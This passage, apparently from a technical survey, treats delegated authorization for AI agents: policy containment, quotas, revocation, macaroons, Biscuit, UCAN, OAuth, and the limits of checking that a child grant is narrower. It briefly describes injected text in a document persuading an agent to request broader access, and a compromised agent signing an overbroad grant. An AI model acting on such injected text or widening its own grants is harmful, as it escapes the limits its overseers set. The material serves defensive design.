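Each statement translates into a Datalog rule, and the rules can be recursive. Containment is still decidable, unlike for Datalog in general, because the statements have only four fixed forms. The permitted changes are also simpler than the 1976 commands, because whether someone may add a statement never depends on which other statements are in force. A sequence of changes therefore cannot simulate a computer. Li and colleagues leave restrictions that depend on the current state to future work.

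### Rules that nobody has written yet

Administrators sometimes have to check a policy before they have finished it. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (Gheorghiu, 2026) studies robust properties, which are those that hold in every extension of a policy. An extension keeps all the present rules and may add any others.

A program can test a simple implication by checking only one of the infinitely many extensions. Suppose a conference has not yet appointed its chair, and the organisers want to know whether Alice could assign reviewers if they chose her. The program adds the fact `chair(alice)` and tries to derive `may_assign(alice)`. If it succeeds, the same derivation works in every extension in which Alice is chair, because the rules contain no "not" and new rules cannot undo a derivation. If it fails, the policy with that one extra fact is a counterexample.

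This resembles the frozen-database test, but Gheorghiu also uses invented statements. Some properties concern every conclusion that follows no matter which of several candidates becomes chair. To check such a property, the program creates a new statement, adds a rule that derives it from each candidate's appointment, and tries to prove it. Nothing else in the policy mentions the new statement, so a proof of it works for any other such conclusion, and the program doesn't have to try each one.

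Gheorghiu proves that a property is robust exactly when a search of this kind finds a proof, so every robust property has a finite proof even though it concerns infinitely many policies. Gheorghiu also calls the procedure decidable, but the theorem does not show that the search always ends. The search does end for an implication between two facts under ordinary Datalog rules, because the program only has to run the rules to their fixed point.

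Robustness is usually too demanding for comparing a child grant with its parent. In the terms of Li and colleagues, it assumes that every role may grow and none may shrink. Someone could therefore add agent9 directly to `finance.overdue` but not to `company.invoices`, and containment would fail. Containment would be robust only if the rules also put every member of `finance.overdue` into `company.invoices`.

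Gheorghiu overlooks this kind of extension in one example, where a rule lets reviewers delegate a paper only to someone without a conflict of interest. Gheorghiu concludes that no extension can contain a delegation to someone with a conflict, because the delegation must have come from that rule. But an extension may add the delegation as a plain fact. To make the property robust, the policy needs a separate rule that makes the whole policy invalid if a paper is delegated to someone with a conflict.

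The method also assumes that nobody removes a rule, so it does not cover revocation. Gheorghiu leaves single-use tokens and quotas to future work, since using them uses up permissions.

### Counting earlier actions

To enforce a quota, a policy must account for what the agent has already done. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a policy based only on the current request can cap one transfer but cannot account for earlier ones. The same problem arises without numeric limits. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and send external email, and can leak the documents by doing both. If the parent forbids this combination and the child does not, the child has broader permission over sequences of actions, even if it has fewer tools.

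An overseer could treat the running total as one more fact and use ordinary containment. This is sound if both policies use the same total, but it can reject a narrower child. Suppose the parent again allows $1,000 a day to each recipient, and the child allows at most two transfers a day to each recipient, of up to $500 each. The child can never exceed the parent's limit. But if the check covers every combination of facts, it includes the impossible state in which a recipient has already received $900 in zero transfers. In that state, the child allows another $500 and the parent does not, so the check rejects the child.

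No sequence of actions leads to such a state. The overseer can show this by proving the invariant that the total is never more than $500 times the number of transfers. It holds at the start of the day, and every transfer the child allows preserves it. Becker (2009) uses automated theorem proving to check invariants of this kind for policies whose actions add and remove facts. The proofs cover all sequences of actions, even with infinitely many possible people and objects. For finite systems, Becker also uses AI planning to search for a sequence that reaches a given state, which can produce a counterexample.

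### Policies that never block anything

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) examines policies with counters for AI agents that send email and transfer money. One question is whether a given policy ever blocks anything. A policy author might ask this to find a rule that has no effect because of a mistake.

Deciding whether a policy ever blocks an action is a special case of deciding containment over sequences. Suppose the parent is that policy and the child allows every sequence of actions. The child is then contained in the parent exactly when the parent never blocks anything. So if no program can decide whether policies in a given language ever block an action, no program can decide containment for that language either.

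Ray proves that the question is undecidable if a policy can have two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero. The proof uses a two-counter machine, which follows a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds one to a counter and names the next instruction. Another tests whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine goes to one instruction, and if not, it subtracts one from the counter and goes to another. A third kind stops the machine. Such machines can carry out any computation, so no program can decide for every one of them whether it stops.

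To turn a machine into a policy, Ray has the policy store the two counters and the number of the current instruction. Each time the agent takes an action called `tick`, the policy carries out one instruction. It blocks the tick that would reach the stop instruction, so it blocks an action if and only if the machine eventually stops. Enforcing the policy is easy because each tick requires only one small update.

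The question becomes decidable, in PSPACE, for policies under three main restrictions:

- Counters only go up.
- A rule compares a counter, or a counter plus the amount in the current request, with a fixed number and never with another counter.
- The parts of the policy work separately, so no part reads another part's counters.

The second restriction is necessary even when counters only go up. If a rule could compare total payments with total refunds, the difference would act as a balance that goes up and down. The fragment therefore excludes a transfer cap that is restored by refunds, although one such balance is not enough for Ray's undecidability proof.

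### A daily transfer cap

One of Ray's examples limits how much an agent may transfer to each recipient in a day. The policy keeps a separate counter for every pair of recipient and day, starting at zero. With a cap of $1,000, it works like this:

| Proposed transfer | Counter before | Decision | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, $600 to Ann | 0 | allow | 600 |
| Monday, $700 to Bob | 0 | allow | 700 |
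| Monday, $500 to Ann | 600 | block | 600 |
| Tuesday, $500 to Ann | 0 | allow | 500 |

Ann's counter does not need to go down on Tuesday, because the new day has its own counter. A trusted clock has to supply the date, or the agent could claim that a new day had begun.

The numbers of recipients, days and possible amounts are unlimited, but two shortcuts make the analysis finite. The first treats every total above $1,000 as $1,001. The total only rises, so once it passes the cap it can never fall back, and the differences between larger totals do not matter. In whole dollars, this leaves 1,002 possible totals. The program simplifies the amounts of single transfers in the same way.

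The second shortcut considers only one recipient on one day. If a sequence ends in a blocked transfer, a program can remove every transfer to other recipients or on other days. This doesn't change the counter for the blocked transfer, so that transfer is still blocked. In this example, the program soon finds that a single transfer of $1,001 is blocked.

A cap with 30 digits takes up little space in a policy but allows about 10³⁰ possible totals. Searching them may take very long, but the program needs to store only one total at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE.

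Ray's theorem concerns a single policy, but the same shortcuts can compare two policies that both count by recipient and day. The program applies both policies to the same transfers and looks for a sequence in which the child allows every transfer but the parent blocks at least one. For the child with two transfers of at most $500, it must check about 3,000 combinations of total and number of transfers, and it finds no such sequence. If the child allowed a third transfer, $500, $500, $1 would be a counterexample.

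Ray's fragment also covers revocation. A policy can permanently record that the user has revoked access and block every later message. If a child copies the parent's permission to send messages but leaves out this rule, the sequence "revoke, send" is a counterexample because only the child allows it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for automated revocation of delegated permissions. For the child to remain narrower, a revocation that stops the parent must also stop the child.

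### Permissions that run out

When each use consumes a permission, even a change that looks more generous can block something. *Agenra* (2026), which introduces a policy language for such permissions, warns that a permissive change can break a task if an early call uses up authority needed later. Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete file B and one to delete file A. The policy always uses the first permission on the list that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file:

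| Action | Original permissions | Wider permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | uses "delete A" | uses "delete A or B" |
| Delete B | uses "delete B" | refused, because only "delete A" is left |

Each permission on the new list is at least as broad as the one it replaces, but the new list does not allow a sequence that the old one allowed. If the old list were the child and the new one the parent, a check that compared permissions one by one would wrongly accept the child. *Agenra* therefore analyses whole workflows of bounded length and tracks which permissions each call uses up.

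An overseer also has to know how much of a budget is left at the moment of delegation. Suppose a parent with a $1,000 limit has spent $700 and then creates a child with a $500 limit. The child's limit is lower, but the child can spend $500, while the parent had only $300 left.

Muruaga avoids this by making the child inherit what the parent has already used. Each resource has a score for the damage an agent could do with it, and each agent has a limit on its total score. Muruaga proves that the resources within an agent's remaining limit never increase from one delegation to the next, but the proof depends on this inheritance. In the payments example, the child would start at $700, so a limit of $500 would allow no payments and a limit of $900 would leave $200. Several children with a $900 limit could still overspend together unless they shared one running total.

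## Narrowing by adding conditions instead of comparing policies

An overseer can avoid comparing two policies by defining the child's policy in terms of its parent's. The child's policy allows a request if the parent's policy allows it and an added condition holds. The enforcement point checks both on every request.

Write P for the parent, K for the added condition and C for the child. For any state of the facts D:

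1. C(D) consists of the requests that are in both P(D) and K(D).
2. So every request in C(D) is in P(D).

This is the definition of containment. The proof holds for any P and K, including recursive Datalog and first-order policies, which no program can always compare. The enforcement point only has to evaluate each part for one request against the current facts. If the second agent delegates further, it adds another condition and the same proof applies.

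The finance agent's first child policy allowed reading overdue invoices from North, and it became too broad when the company moved North to another agent. Suppose the finance agent had instead written "whatever I may read, if the invoice is overdue and the customer is in North". On Tuesday, "whatever I may read" would have stopped covering invoices in North, so the second agent would have lost access to them at the same moment as the finance agent.

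Spending limits work the same way. Suppose the parent may transfer $1,000 a day to each recipient, and each child must satisfy both that limit and its own limit of $500 per transfer. If the children's transfers count towards the parent's total, the enforcement point refuses a third $500 transfer to the same recipient that day, whichever child requests it. The child also stays within the parent's permissions when the parent's rules change, provided the enforcement point applies the current rules and not an old copy.

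The enforcement point has to evaluate the parts separately and then combine the results. Joining their text does not always work, as the CEL expression without parentheses showed.

### Macaroons

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced a token for cloud services, called a macaroon, that can be narrowed by adding conditions, called caveats. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add caveats without contacting the service that issued the token, but cannot remove them.

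The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code for a new message, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Each code in a macaroon serves as the key for the next. In one example, a storage service issues a token for all its data, which it stores in numbered chunks, and two holders narrow it in turn:

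| Token allows | Code that the token carries |
|---|---|
| everything | s₀ = HMAC(root key, random identifier) |
| chunks 100 to 500 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") |
| reading chunks 100 to 500 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read") |

The last token lists both caveats but carries only s₂. Its holder would need s₁ to remove the read-only caveat, and it never received s₁. The service knows the root key, so it can recompute the whole series from the identifier and the caveats. If the result matches s₂, nobody has removed or changed a caveat, and the service then checks that the request satisfies them all.

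Adding a caveat that is looser than an earlier one does not widen access. In a second example, an online forum holds a macaroon that lets it read and write chunks 100 to 500 until 8 May. It derives a token that lets one user reach chunk 235 from one network address until 1 May. If the forum had written 15 May in the user's token by mistake, the token would still have expired on 8 May. Both time limits must hold, so the service never has to compare the two dates.

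A caveat can also depend on information that the service does not have. Suppose the owner of a private image wants to email a link that only members of a group can open, and a different company keeps the membership list. The owner adds a caveat that requires fresh proof of membership from that company. Each recipient has to get the proof and send it with the request. Birgisson and colleagues call this a third-party caveat and regard it as their main innovation.

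Macaroons have two weaknesses for delegation between agents. Only a service with the root key can verify them, and anyone with that key can also create new ones. Macaroons are bearer tokens, so a thief who copies one can use it unless a caveat ties it to a particular user or device.

### Biscuit and hidden facts

Biscuit, an open-source token format hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so any program that has the issuer's public key can verify a token. A token is a series of blocks. The first block gives the holder its rights, and later blocks contain checks, which are queries that must succeed before the enforcement point permits a request. Biscuit expresses both rights and checks in a version of Datalog.

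In Datalog, adding facts to a policy can create permissions. A block may contain facts as well as checks, so adding a block does not automatically narrow the token. Suppose the first block contains the fact `right("north.csv", "read")`, and the enforcement point allows a request when it finds a matching `right` fact. An agent then adds a block containing the fact `right("payroll.csv", "read")` and a check that the operation is "read".

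| Request | If the enforcement point's policy can use the new fact | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| read north.csv | allows | allows |
| read payroll.csv | allows | refuses |

According to its library documentation, Biscuit prevents this by letting the rules and checks in a block use only facts from that block or earlier ones, and by running the enforcement point's own policy in the context of the first block. An older version of the language, described in Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial*, instead marked facts about basic rights with `#authority`, and only the first block or the verifier could add those facts.

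The rule also protects the checks of agents earlier in the chain. Suppose the finance agent's block requires `approved("north.csv")`. If that check could use later facts, the second agent could approve the file by adding the missing fact. Under Biscuit's rule, the second agent's facts can affect only its own checks and those of later blocks. That agent can make its own check trivial, but then its token allows exactly what the parent token allows.

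The two-line proof therefore holds only if nothing the child adds can change the answer to the parent's part. Biscuit ensures this without comparing any Datalog programs, but the enforcement point needs a logic engine to run the rules, which is one reason Niyikiza chose typed limits instead.

### UCAN

In the User-Controlled Authorization Network, or UCAN, one party signs a delegation to another, which can sign a narrower delegation to a third. The working group has published UCAN's delegation specification as version 1.0.0-rc.1, a release candidate. The design combines comparison with added conditions. Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a report for an industry group called the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describe how each part narrows:

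- Commands are paths. A delegation for `/crud` covers `/crud/read` but not `/stack/pop`.
- Each delegation can have a start time and an end time. The chain is valid from the latest start to the earliest end.
- Policy statements set conditions on the arguments of a call, and every later delegation inherits them.

Suppose the finance agent's delegation requires the region to be North or East, and the finance agent adds a statement that the status must be "overdue". UCAN's enforcement point, the executor, checks the arguments of each call against both statements. The finance agent's own delegation does not have to mention status, although it would have to in Niyikiza's tokens.

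### Combining a parent grant with a request

For simple limits, a program can work out the combined conditions in advance and write them as one ordinary grant. Asor's rule of taking the tighter of each pair of limits produces the meet of the parent grant and the requested grant, which is the broadest grant that is no broader than either. Suppose the second agent requests more than the finance agent holds:

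| Limit | Parent | Request | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | North, East | North, West | North |
| Expiry | 3 pm | 2 pm | 2 pm |

The result stays within the parent permission no matter what the second agent requests. Even if malicious text in a document persuades the agent to request every region, it gets only North and East. A reviewer can also read the result at a glance.

This works only if the language can express the combined condition and the delegating software computes the meet correctly. A compromised agent could sign a broader grant instead, so Asor's enforcement point still compares every child grant with its parent. A macaroon doesn't need this comparison because it still contains the parent's caveats, and the service applies them directly.

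### The cost of keeping the whole chain

When each grant adds conditions, the enforcement point needs every condition in the chain, not just those in the last grant. It also needs the facts each condition uses and a program that can evaluate it. Zagidulin and Caballero describe three ways for the conditions to reach the enforcement point. In Authorization Capabilities, or zCaps, the agent sends the full chain with each request. UCAN lets the executor fetch earlier delegations from local storage or a network. KYA-OS, which builds on zCaps, keeps delegations in a registry, so the enforcement point may be unable to verify a request when it cannot reach the registry.

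An enforcement point that skips a condition it does not understand would allow too much. KYA-OS therefore requires a child to copy unfamiliar conditions word for word and a verifier to reject the request if it cannot evaluate a condition.

Keeping the whole chain also reveals who delegated what. Zagidulin and Caballero found that none of the specifications they surveyed hides the parties in a chain from the verifier. They recommend a fresh identifier for each delegation, so that a verifier can check the chain without linking its parties to other chains.

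A human reviewer may find the child policy hard to understand. Suppose the last condition in a chain is "at most $5,000" and a condition four delegations earlier is "at most $500". A reviewer who reads only the last grant will think the agent can spend ten times its actual limit. A program can display the tighter limit when the conditions are numeric, but conditions that search a database or refer to nested groups may have no description shorter than the full list of conditions.

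UCAN's Powerline feature passes on everything that others delegate to an agent, including future delegations. The child stays within its parent's authority, but a reviewer cannot know at approval what the child will eventually be able to do. The specification forbids using Powerline for the first delegation of a resource and advises care in using it.

### Grants that a server writes

The proof does not apply when someone writes a new grant instead of adding to an old one. In OAuth token exchange, an agent sends its token to an authorization server, which issues a new token, often with fewer permissions. The agent cannot narrow its own token, so it has to contact the server each time it delegates.

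The new token can include an `act` claim, which lists the agents that have acted so far. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this claim identifies the agents but not the limits that applied at each step, and that the server writes it without cryptographic confirmation from the delegating agent. A service that receives the token therefore cannot check that the permissions have only narrowed, and has to trust that the server compared them correctly.

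The server could keep the guarantee by copying the parent's conditions into the new token and adding more. But ordinary OAuth permissions are short strings such as "read", with no place for a condition. Liu and colleagues propose a `delegation_chain` claim that records each delegation step and can include that step's policy constraints.

Delegation to another organisation can be harder. Suppose the finance agent asks an outside agency's agent to phone late payers. That agent uses the agency's phone system, which the finance agent has no permission to use. Adding conditions to the finance agent's grant can't produce that permission, because the grant never included it.

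AAuth, a proposed protocol from one of OAuth's designers, accepts this. When one agent calls another in this way, a server that represents the user judges each step against the user's overall task, and the second agent's permission need not be a subset of the first's. The AAuth specification calls this approach "more flexible than algebraic attenuation rules". An overseer therefore cannot rely on the second permission being within the first, and has to trust the server's judgement about whether each step serves the task.

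Organisations that agree on a common vocabulary can still use a chain of delegations. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes a web request header that carries the whole chain between organisations. The verifier checks every link and rejects the chain if any link is broader than the one before.

### How current specifications compare

Zagidulin and Caballero's working group agreed on its report on 17 November 2026, and the Foundation's steering committee has yet to approve it. The report compares the following specifications:

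| Specification | Must a child be narrower? | Who creates the next grant | Where the narrowing is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | only if the server narrows it | authorization server | at the server, when it issues the token |
| AAuth | no; a parent can narrow a sub-agent's requests | user's server | at the user's server, or by the parent for sub-agents |
| zCaps | yes | the holder, offline | at the resource, for every link |
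| UCAN | yes | the holder, offline | at the executor, for every link |
| KYA-OS | yes | the holder, offline | at the verifier, for every link |
| Cedar | no | an administrator | nowhere at run time; a separate tool can compare policies |
| AuthZEN | no | outside the specification | nowhere |
| dSD-JWT | no | the holder, offline | nowhere; the verifier checks only the signatures |

AuthZEN is a standard way for software to check whether a policy allows a request. dSD-JWT is a draft specification for passing on signed credentials. A holder of a dSD-JWT credential can extend a valid chain with any permission, because the draft leaves rules about narrowing to a later document. Valid signatures therefore show who delegated to whom, but not whether the permission became narrower.

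Added conditions narrow a grant only if nobody can remove them later. The report describes SpiceDB, a permissions database, as only partly supporting attenuation because a later assignment can drop a condition that was added when the permission was first assigned. Cedar has a safer way to add restrictions, because extra "forbid" rules can only reduce what a set of policies allows. But Cedar does not stop an administrator from writing a broader "permit" rule for the second agent.

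The three specifications that require narrowing mostly use simple comparisons in practice. zCaps have a field for arbitrary conditions, but Zagidulin and Caballero found that deployments leave it empty and narrow the list of actions, the expiry time or the web address instead. For example, a child can extend the parent's address `/bars/123` to reach only one item below it. KYA-OS standardises two conditions, an expiry date and a maximum amount. The proof permits conditions in any language, but agents from different organisations need a shared language, and the report ranks the lack of one as the most important gap.

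The report suggests a language like Cedar for these conditions. A delegating agent could then check in advance that its child's conditions are narrower. Zagidulin and Caballero treat this check as an optimisation, because it only spares an agent from carrying a grant that the resource will later refuse.

Practitioners have reportedly found that conditions written in plain English and interpreted by a language model work surprisingly well. If the model judges only the added condition, its mistakes cannot give the child grant more access than its parent has. At worst, the model approves everything and the child is as broad as its parent. However, if the child delegates further, it becomes the parent of a new grant, and both grants include the condition. The enforcement point should therefore ask the model once per request and use the same answer for both. Otherwise the model might reject an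 action under the parent grant but approve it under the child.

### Does the condition remove anything?

A child made by adding a condition is always contained in its parent, but it may not be strictly narrower. If a token already allows only chunks 100 to 500, a caveat that limits it to chunks 1 to 1,000 changes nothing.

Like the extra condition in the earlier Datalog rule, K removes something from P exactly when P is not contained in K. For recursive Datalog and first-order policies, no program can determine in every case whether K removes anything.

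A delegating agent can prove that a condition removes something by supplying one example of a state of the facts and a request. The overseer evaluates the parent and the condition on the example and confirms that only the parent allows the request. For the repaired invoice policy, an invoice from North that is not yet overdue is enough. If the agent fails to find an example, one may still exist.

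### Does the child allow anything?

Added conditions can also remove too much. If someone adds "chunk 600" to the token for chunks 100 to 500, the signature is still valid but the token no longer allows anything. To find such mistakes, a program has to decide whether P and K can ever allow the same request, which is an emptiness question. Strictness is an emptiness question too, but about "P and not K". The two can differ greatly in difficulty:

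| Language of P and K | Can "P and not K" hold? | Can "P and K" hold? |
|---|---|---|
| And, or and not over yes-or-no attributes | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Conjunctive queries | coNP-complete | easy |
| Datalog | undecidable | decidable |
| First-order policies | undecidable | undecidable |

In the Datalog row, "P and K" is an ordinary Datalog policy, so the single-run test can determine whether it allows nothing. However, "P and not K" can't be written in Datalog.

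A child that allows some requests may still be useless for its task. If U describes the requests that would help, the program has to decide whether "P and K and U" can hold, which is the same kind of question. An overseer usually needs less. If the second agent has a plan, the overseer can evaluate each planned request against the present facts before work begins. This takes only ordinary evaluation, but a later change in the facts may still block the plan.

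### Who may set the ceiling

With macaroons and similar tokens, the agent that holds a grant decides how much of it to pass on. Some designers want the resource owner to limit this too, for instance by capping the number of further delegations.

Karp (2026) argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that such caps make systems less secure. Suppose an agent is allowed to query and update a database but has reached its delegation limit. If it uses a program it does not fully trust to run a query, it cannot give that program a query-only grant. It may instead hand over its own credentials, which also allow updates, and the logs then cannot show which of them made a change. Even if it cannot share its credentials, it can make requests on the program's behalf. A cap can also break legitimate work when a company adds a step to its internal process. Karp prefers a request such as "please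 do not delegate", which an agent may override if it records a reason. Zagidulin and Caballero agree that bans on delegation are a mistake, but none of the specifications they surveyed can express such a request.

In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) argue for an owner's ceiling where companies share data under contract. Their example is a certificate of origin, a trade document containing public facts, commercial quantities and the identities of the companies involved. The contract lets a customer's main agent read the public facts and quantities for customs clearance. The owner's ceiling lets any sub-agent read only the public facts, for the same purpose, and forbids further delegation. A sub-agent can therefore check the product's classification, but it cannot read the recipient's name to look the recipient up.

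An owner's ceiling is one more condition in the chain, so the child is contained in its parent with or without it. Lee and Lee describe two drawbacks. Every action needs a decision from the owner's policy server, and cutting off one sub-agent means amending the contract. The ceiling also limits only what a sub-agent can obtain directly. Lee and Lee concede that the main agent can paste data it has lawfully read into a sub-agent's instructions, which is close to Karp's point about making requests for others.

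Karp's objection is strongest against caps on the number of delegations, because these block even very narrow grants. A ceiling on which fields a sub-agent may read still lets the main agent delegate narrower access, so it creates less pressure to share credentials. Neither side has measured the effect on credential sharing. Karp relies on years of consulting experience, and Lee and Lee have not evaluated their ceiling.

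An owner who sets a ceiling must also control the labels it depends on. If someone relabels the recipient's name as a public fact, every sub-agent is allowed to read it, even though the policy text has not changed. Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to an agreement and its labels. Six only relabelled a field, and all six changed what agents could access. A program that checked the policy text for risky changes passed all six. Lee and Lee therefore propose that two people review any change to a label.

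## Checks that must sometimes answer "cannot tell"

An overseer doesn't need to compare two grants when the child is made by adding conditions to the parent, but it does when someone writes the child grant from scratch, as an authorization server does in token exchange. If exact comparison is impossible or takes too long, a program can return one of three answers: "narrower", "not narrower" with a counterexample, or "cannot tell". An enforcement point has to permit or refuse, so the cautious choice is to refuse when the answer is "cannot tell".

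### Why the mistaken refusals never run out

Take a language such as recursive Datalog, in which no program can decide containment. Let V be any check that always halts and never accepts a child that is not contained in its parent. Suppose V rejected only finitely many pairs in which the child is contained. Those pairs would fit in a list, and a second program could work like this:

1. Run V. If V accepts the child, return "narrower".
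2. Otherwise, look for the pair in the list. If it is there, return "narrower".
3. Otherwise, return "not narrower".

This program would always halt with the right answer, which is impossible. V therefore rejects infinitely many children that are contained in their parents. The argument works even if nobody knows which pairs belong on the list, because a program with the right list would still exist.

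The children that V wrongly rejects include more than rewordings of a few awkward grants. If a program could recognise all of these mistakes, it could replace the list in step 2, and V and the program together would again decide containment.

A single parent grant can cause the problem. The proof for Datalog used a grammar that generates every string except complete records of halting runs. Suppose the parent policy comes from such a grammar for a universal machine, which can run any program. Each program then has a child policy that covers every string beginning with the first line of that program's record, and this child is contained in the parent exactly when the program never halts. An overseer who handled only this parent would still reject infinitely many narrower children.

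The argument also applies to languages whose containment problem is decidable but slow to decide. If no polynomial-time program decides containment, every sound check that runs in polynomial time rejects infinitely many narrower children, because a finite list of exceptions could be looked up with almost no extra time. That premise holds for conditions with "and", "or" and "not" if P and NP differ, and it has been proved for languages whose containment problem is complete for double exponential time.

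None of this shows how often an overseer would reject a useful grant. The grants that a good check cannot decide may be ones nobody would write.

### Why proofs do not close the gap

An overseer could accept proofs that a child is narrower instead of relying on one fixed procedure. A person or a language model might find the proof, and a program could check it. But for recursive policies, every sound proof system leaves some true containments without a proof.

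A proof is a finite text, so a program can check all texts in order of length and list every provable containment. If every true containment had a proof, this program and the search for counterexamples would together decide containment. That is impossible, so some true containments have no proof. Adding one of them as an axiom does not solve the problem, because the same argument applies to the enlarged system.

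A child policy that is broader than its parent always has a finite counterexample, but a narrower one may have no finite evidence that it is narrower. Counterexamples can be enormous, and no program can calculate a limit on their size for every pair of policies. An overseer who has searched for a week without finding one therefore still cannot tell whether the child is narrower.

### Conditions for a richer constraint language

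The June version of Niyikiza's draft lets people extend its nine core types with richer constraint languages. Anyone who registers an extension must define a procedure for comparing a child's constraint with its parent's, and the procedure must meet three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Excludes, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | It always finishes, and does not have to solve problems that are undecidable or intractable in general | an open-ended search for proofs or counterexamples |
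| Sound | It accepts only if the parent allows every value that the child allows | random testing, or a language model's opinion |
| Deterministic | Independent implementations return the same result for the same pair | regular expressions in whatever dialect each implementer prefers |

The sample extension `path_containment` meets all three. It limits a path to one folder and everything below it, which the core types cannot express. The program resolves ".." and removes extra slashes, then compares folder names one at a time. "/data/reports" is below "/data", but "/data/../payroll" becomes "/payroll", which is outside it.

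None of the three conditions requires completeness. A procedure that accepts only an identical copy of the parent's constraint would meet them all. For languages without a decidable comparison, Niyikiza requires a conservative rule based on the policy's text and a formal argument that the rule is sound. The registration must also state which narrower pairs the procedure rejects. For an undecidable language, nobody can give an exact test for those pairs, since that test could replace the list in the proof above. A registration can at most describe exactly which pairs the procedure accepts.

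According to an appendix, a language is not suitable merely because a program can decide whether it allows a request. Recursive Datalog, for example, can be evaluated quickly but fails the first condition unless the registration uses a conservative comparison.

Read literally, the condition on intractable problems excludes exact comparison of Cedar policies, which is at least coNP-complete, although the same appendix names Cedar as a possible basis for an extension. A registration could use a conservative comparison instead, or limit the size of the policies so that an exact comparison always finishes quickly.

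### What small test cases can establish

The bounded model checking reported in both versions of the draft, with up to 8 constraints and 8 values, tested whether the comparison rules are sound, not whether any particular pair of grants compares correctly. It found no counterexample, so any unsound case within the tested model must involve at least 9 constraints or 9 values.

For many of the core rules, a short argument also rules out larger counterexamples. Suppose a child's `one_of` list has no new values, as the rule requires, but the child accepts a value v that the parent rejects. If we delete every value except v from both lists, the child's list still has no new values and v is still a counterexample. So a counterexample with a thousand values would imply one with a single value, which the search would have found. Similarly, if `all` wrongly accepted a child, we could keep only the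 parent clause that fails and the child clause paired with it, and still have a counterexample.

Not every language allows this kind of shrinking. The regular expressions that exclude multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 had no counterexample shorter than 210 letters, so testing every name up to 8 letters would have found none.

A bounded search also cannot find errors in anything its model leaves out. The March version of Niyikiza's draft included file-name patterns in which "*" matches any characters except a slash. Its comparison rule accepted "/data/reports/*" as a narrower version of "/data/*", and the draft gave this pair as an example:

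| Path | Parent `/data/*` | Child `/data/reports/*` |
|---|---|---|
| /data/q3.pdf | allows | refuses |
| /data/reports/q3.pdf | refuses, because "*" cannot match the slash after "reports" | allows |

The rule was therefore unsound, although the draft described it as sound. The counterexample needs only two constraints and one value, so the search would have found it if the model had included patterns with this meaning. But Niyikiza used bounded model checking for set-based constraints, and described verification of rules like this one as ongoing. The June version has no pattern type.

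A general proof covers all sizes at once. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes a protocol in which messages between agents carry evidence for their claims, and grants can only narrow. A table lists when one limit implies another, and Ghosh proves each entry. For example, if the child's maximum is no higher than the parent's, any value within the child's limit is also within the parent's. Checking grants against the table rejects some that are no broader than the parent's. If the parent requires an amount equal to 81 and the child requires "at most 81" and "at least 81", the two grants are equivalent. The child still fails because neither of its limits alone implies equality.

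### Time limits and determinism

A solver can decide most such cases, but it usually needs a time limit. Suppose two enforcement points run the same sound solver with a limit of one second. The first finishes in 0.8 seconds and accepts a child permission. The second, on a slower machine, would need 1.3 seconds to check the same permission, so it times out and refuses. Neither allows too much authority, but the delegating agent cannot know in advance where its grant will work, and an auditor who repeats the check later may get a different result.

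This conflicts with the requirement that all implementations agree. Niyikiza recommends time limits for extensions that may be slow to evaluate a request, but not for comparing two grants.

An exact procedure that always finishes has no such problem, because each pair has only one right answer. Implementations that can give up may disagree, but only about which cases to give up on. One remedy is to limit steps instead of seconds, for instance to 100,000 steps on every machine. But different solvers take different steps, so the registration would have to specify one algorithm in full, including the order in which it tries conditions and how it makes any random choices. Improving the solver could then change the verdict on existing grants.

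A limit on the policies themselves is easier to standardise. With at most 16 yes-or-no attributes, there are at most 65,536 kinds of request, and any implementation can check them all, whatever method it uses. Ghosh goes further and uses only the fixed table, so that programs in different languages can apply the same rules without a solver.

Determinism also depends on how programs read their input. Ghosh found that one common program reads the network address 0127.0.0.1 as 87.0.0.1, while another reads it as 127.0.0.1. PCM now marks a claim about an address as "unproven" if standard programs would read it differently. In an earlier draft of PCM, installing a new policy package could also change the verdict on messages that agents had already sent. PCM now uses a fixed table of tools. In Ghosh's tests, two separately written verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

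### Certificates

The overseer can avoid a long search by making the delegating agent do the searching. The agent sends a certificate, which is evidence that the child grant is narrower, and the overseer only verifies it. Ghosh traces this arrangement to proof-carrying code, in which the supplier of an untrusted program includes a proof that the program is safe. Niyikiza's conditions also allow comparison procedures that use "proof-carrying tokens".

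Containment mappings are the easiest case. Suppose the finance agent's rule is the parent and the child adds a condition:

- Parent: `may_read(D) if customer(D, K), region(K, S), assigned(finance, S)`
- Child: `may_read(D) if customer(D, C), region(C, R), assigned(finance, R), overdue(D)`

The certificate is "D to D, K to C, S to R". The overseer first confirms that the requested document and all fixed values map to themselves. It then applies the certificate's substitutions to the parent's three conditions and looks for each result among the child's four, which takes at most 12 comparisons. In general, verification needs at most one comparison for each pair of parent and child conditions, so it takes polynomial time.

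Finding the mapping can be much harder than checking it. In the map-colouring example, a parent rule for 60 countries has 3⁶⁰ possible mappings, or about 4 × 10²⁸. The certificate is a list of 60 colours, and with 150 borders and the child's six conditions, the overseer needs at most 900 comparisons to check it. A false certificate fails the check, so the agent gains nothing by sending one. Every implementation also gives the same result, however the agent found the mapping.

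Other languages are less convenient. We call a certificate short if its length and verification time grow at most polynomially with the size of the policies.

| Policies | Does every narrower child have a short certificate? |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive queries | yes, a mapping for each child rule |
| And, or and not over yes-or-no attributes | only if NP equals coNP, which most theorists doubt |
| Conjunctive queries with order comparisons | probably not, since different orders may need different mappings |
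| Regular expressions | only if NP equals PSPACE, which most theorists doubt |
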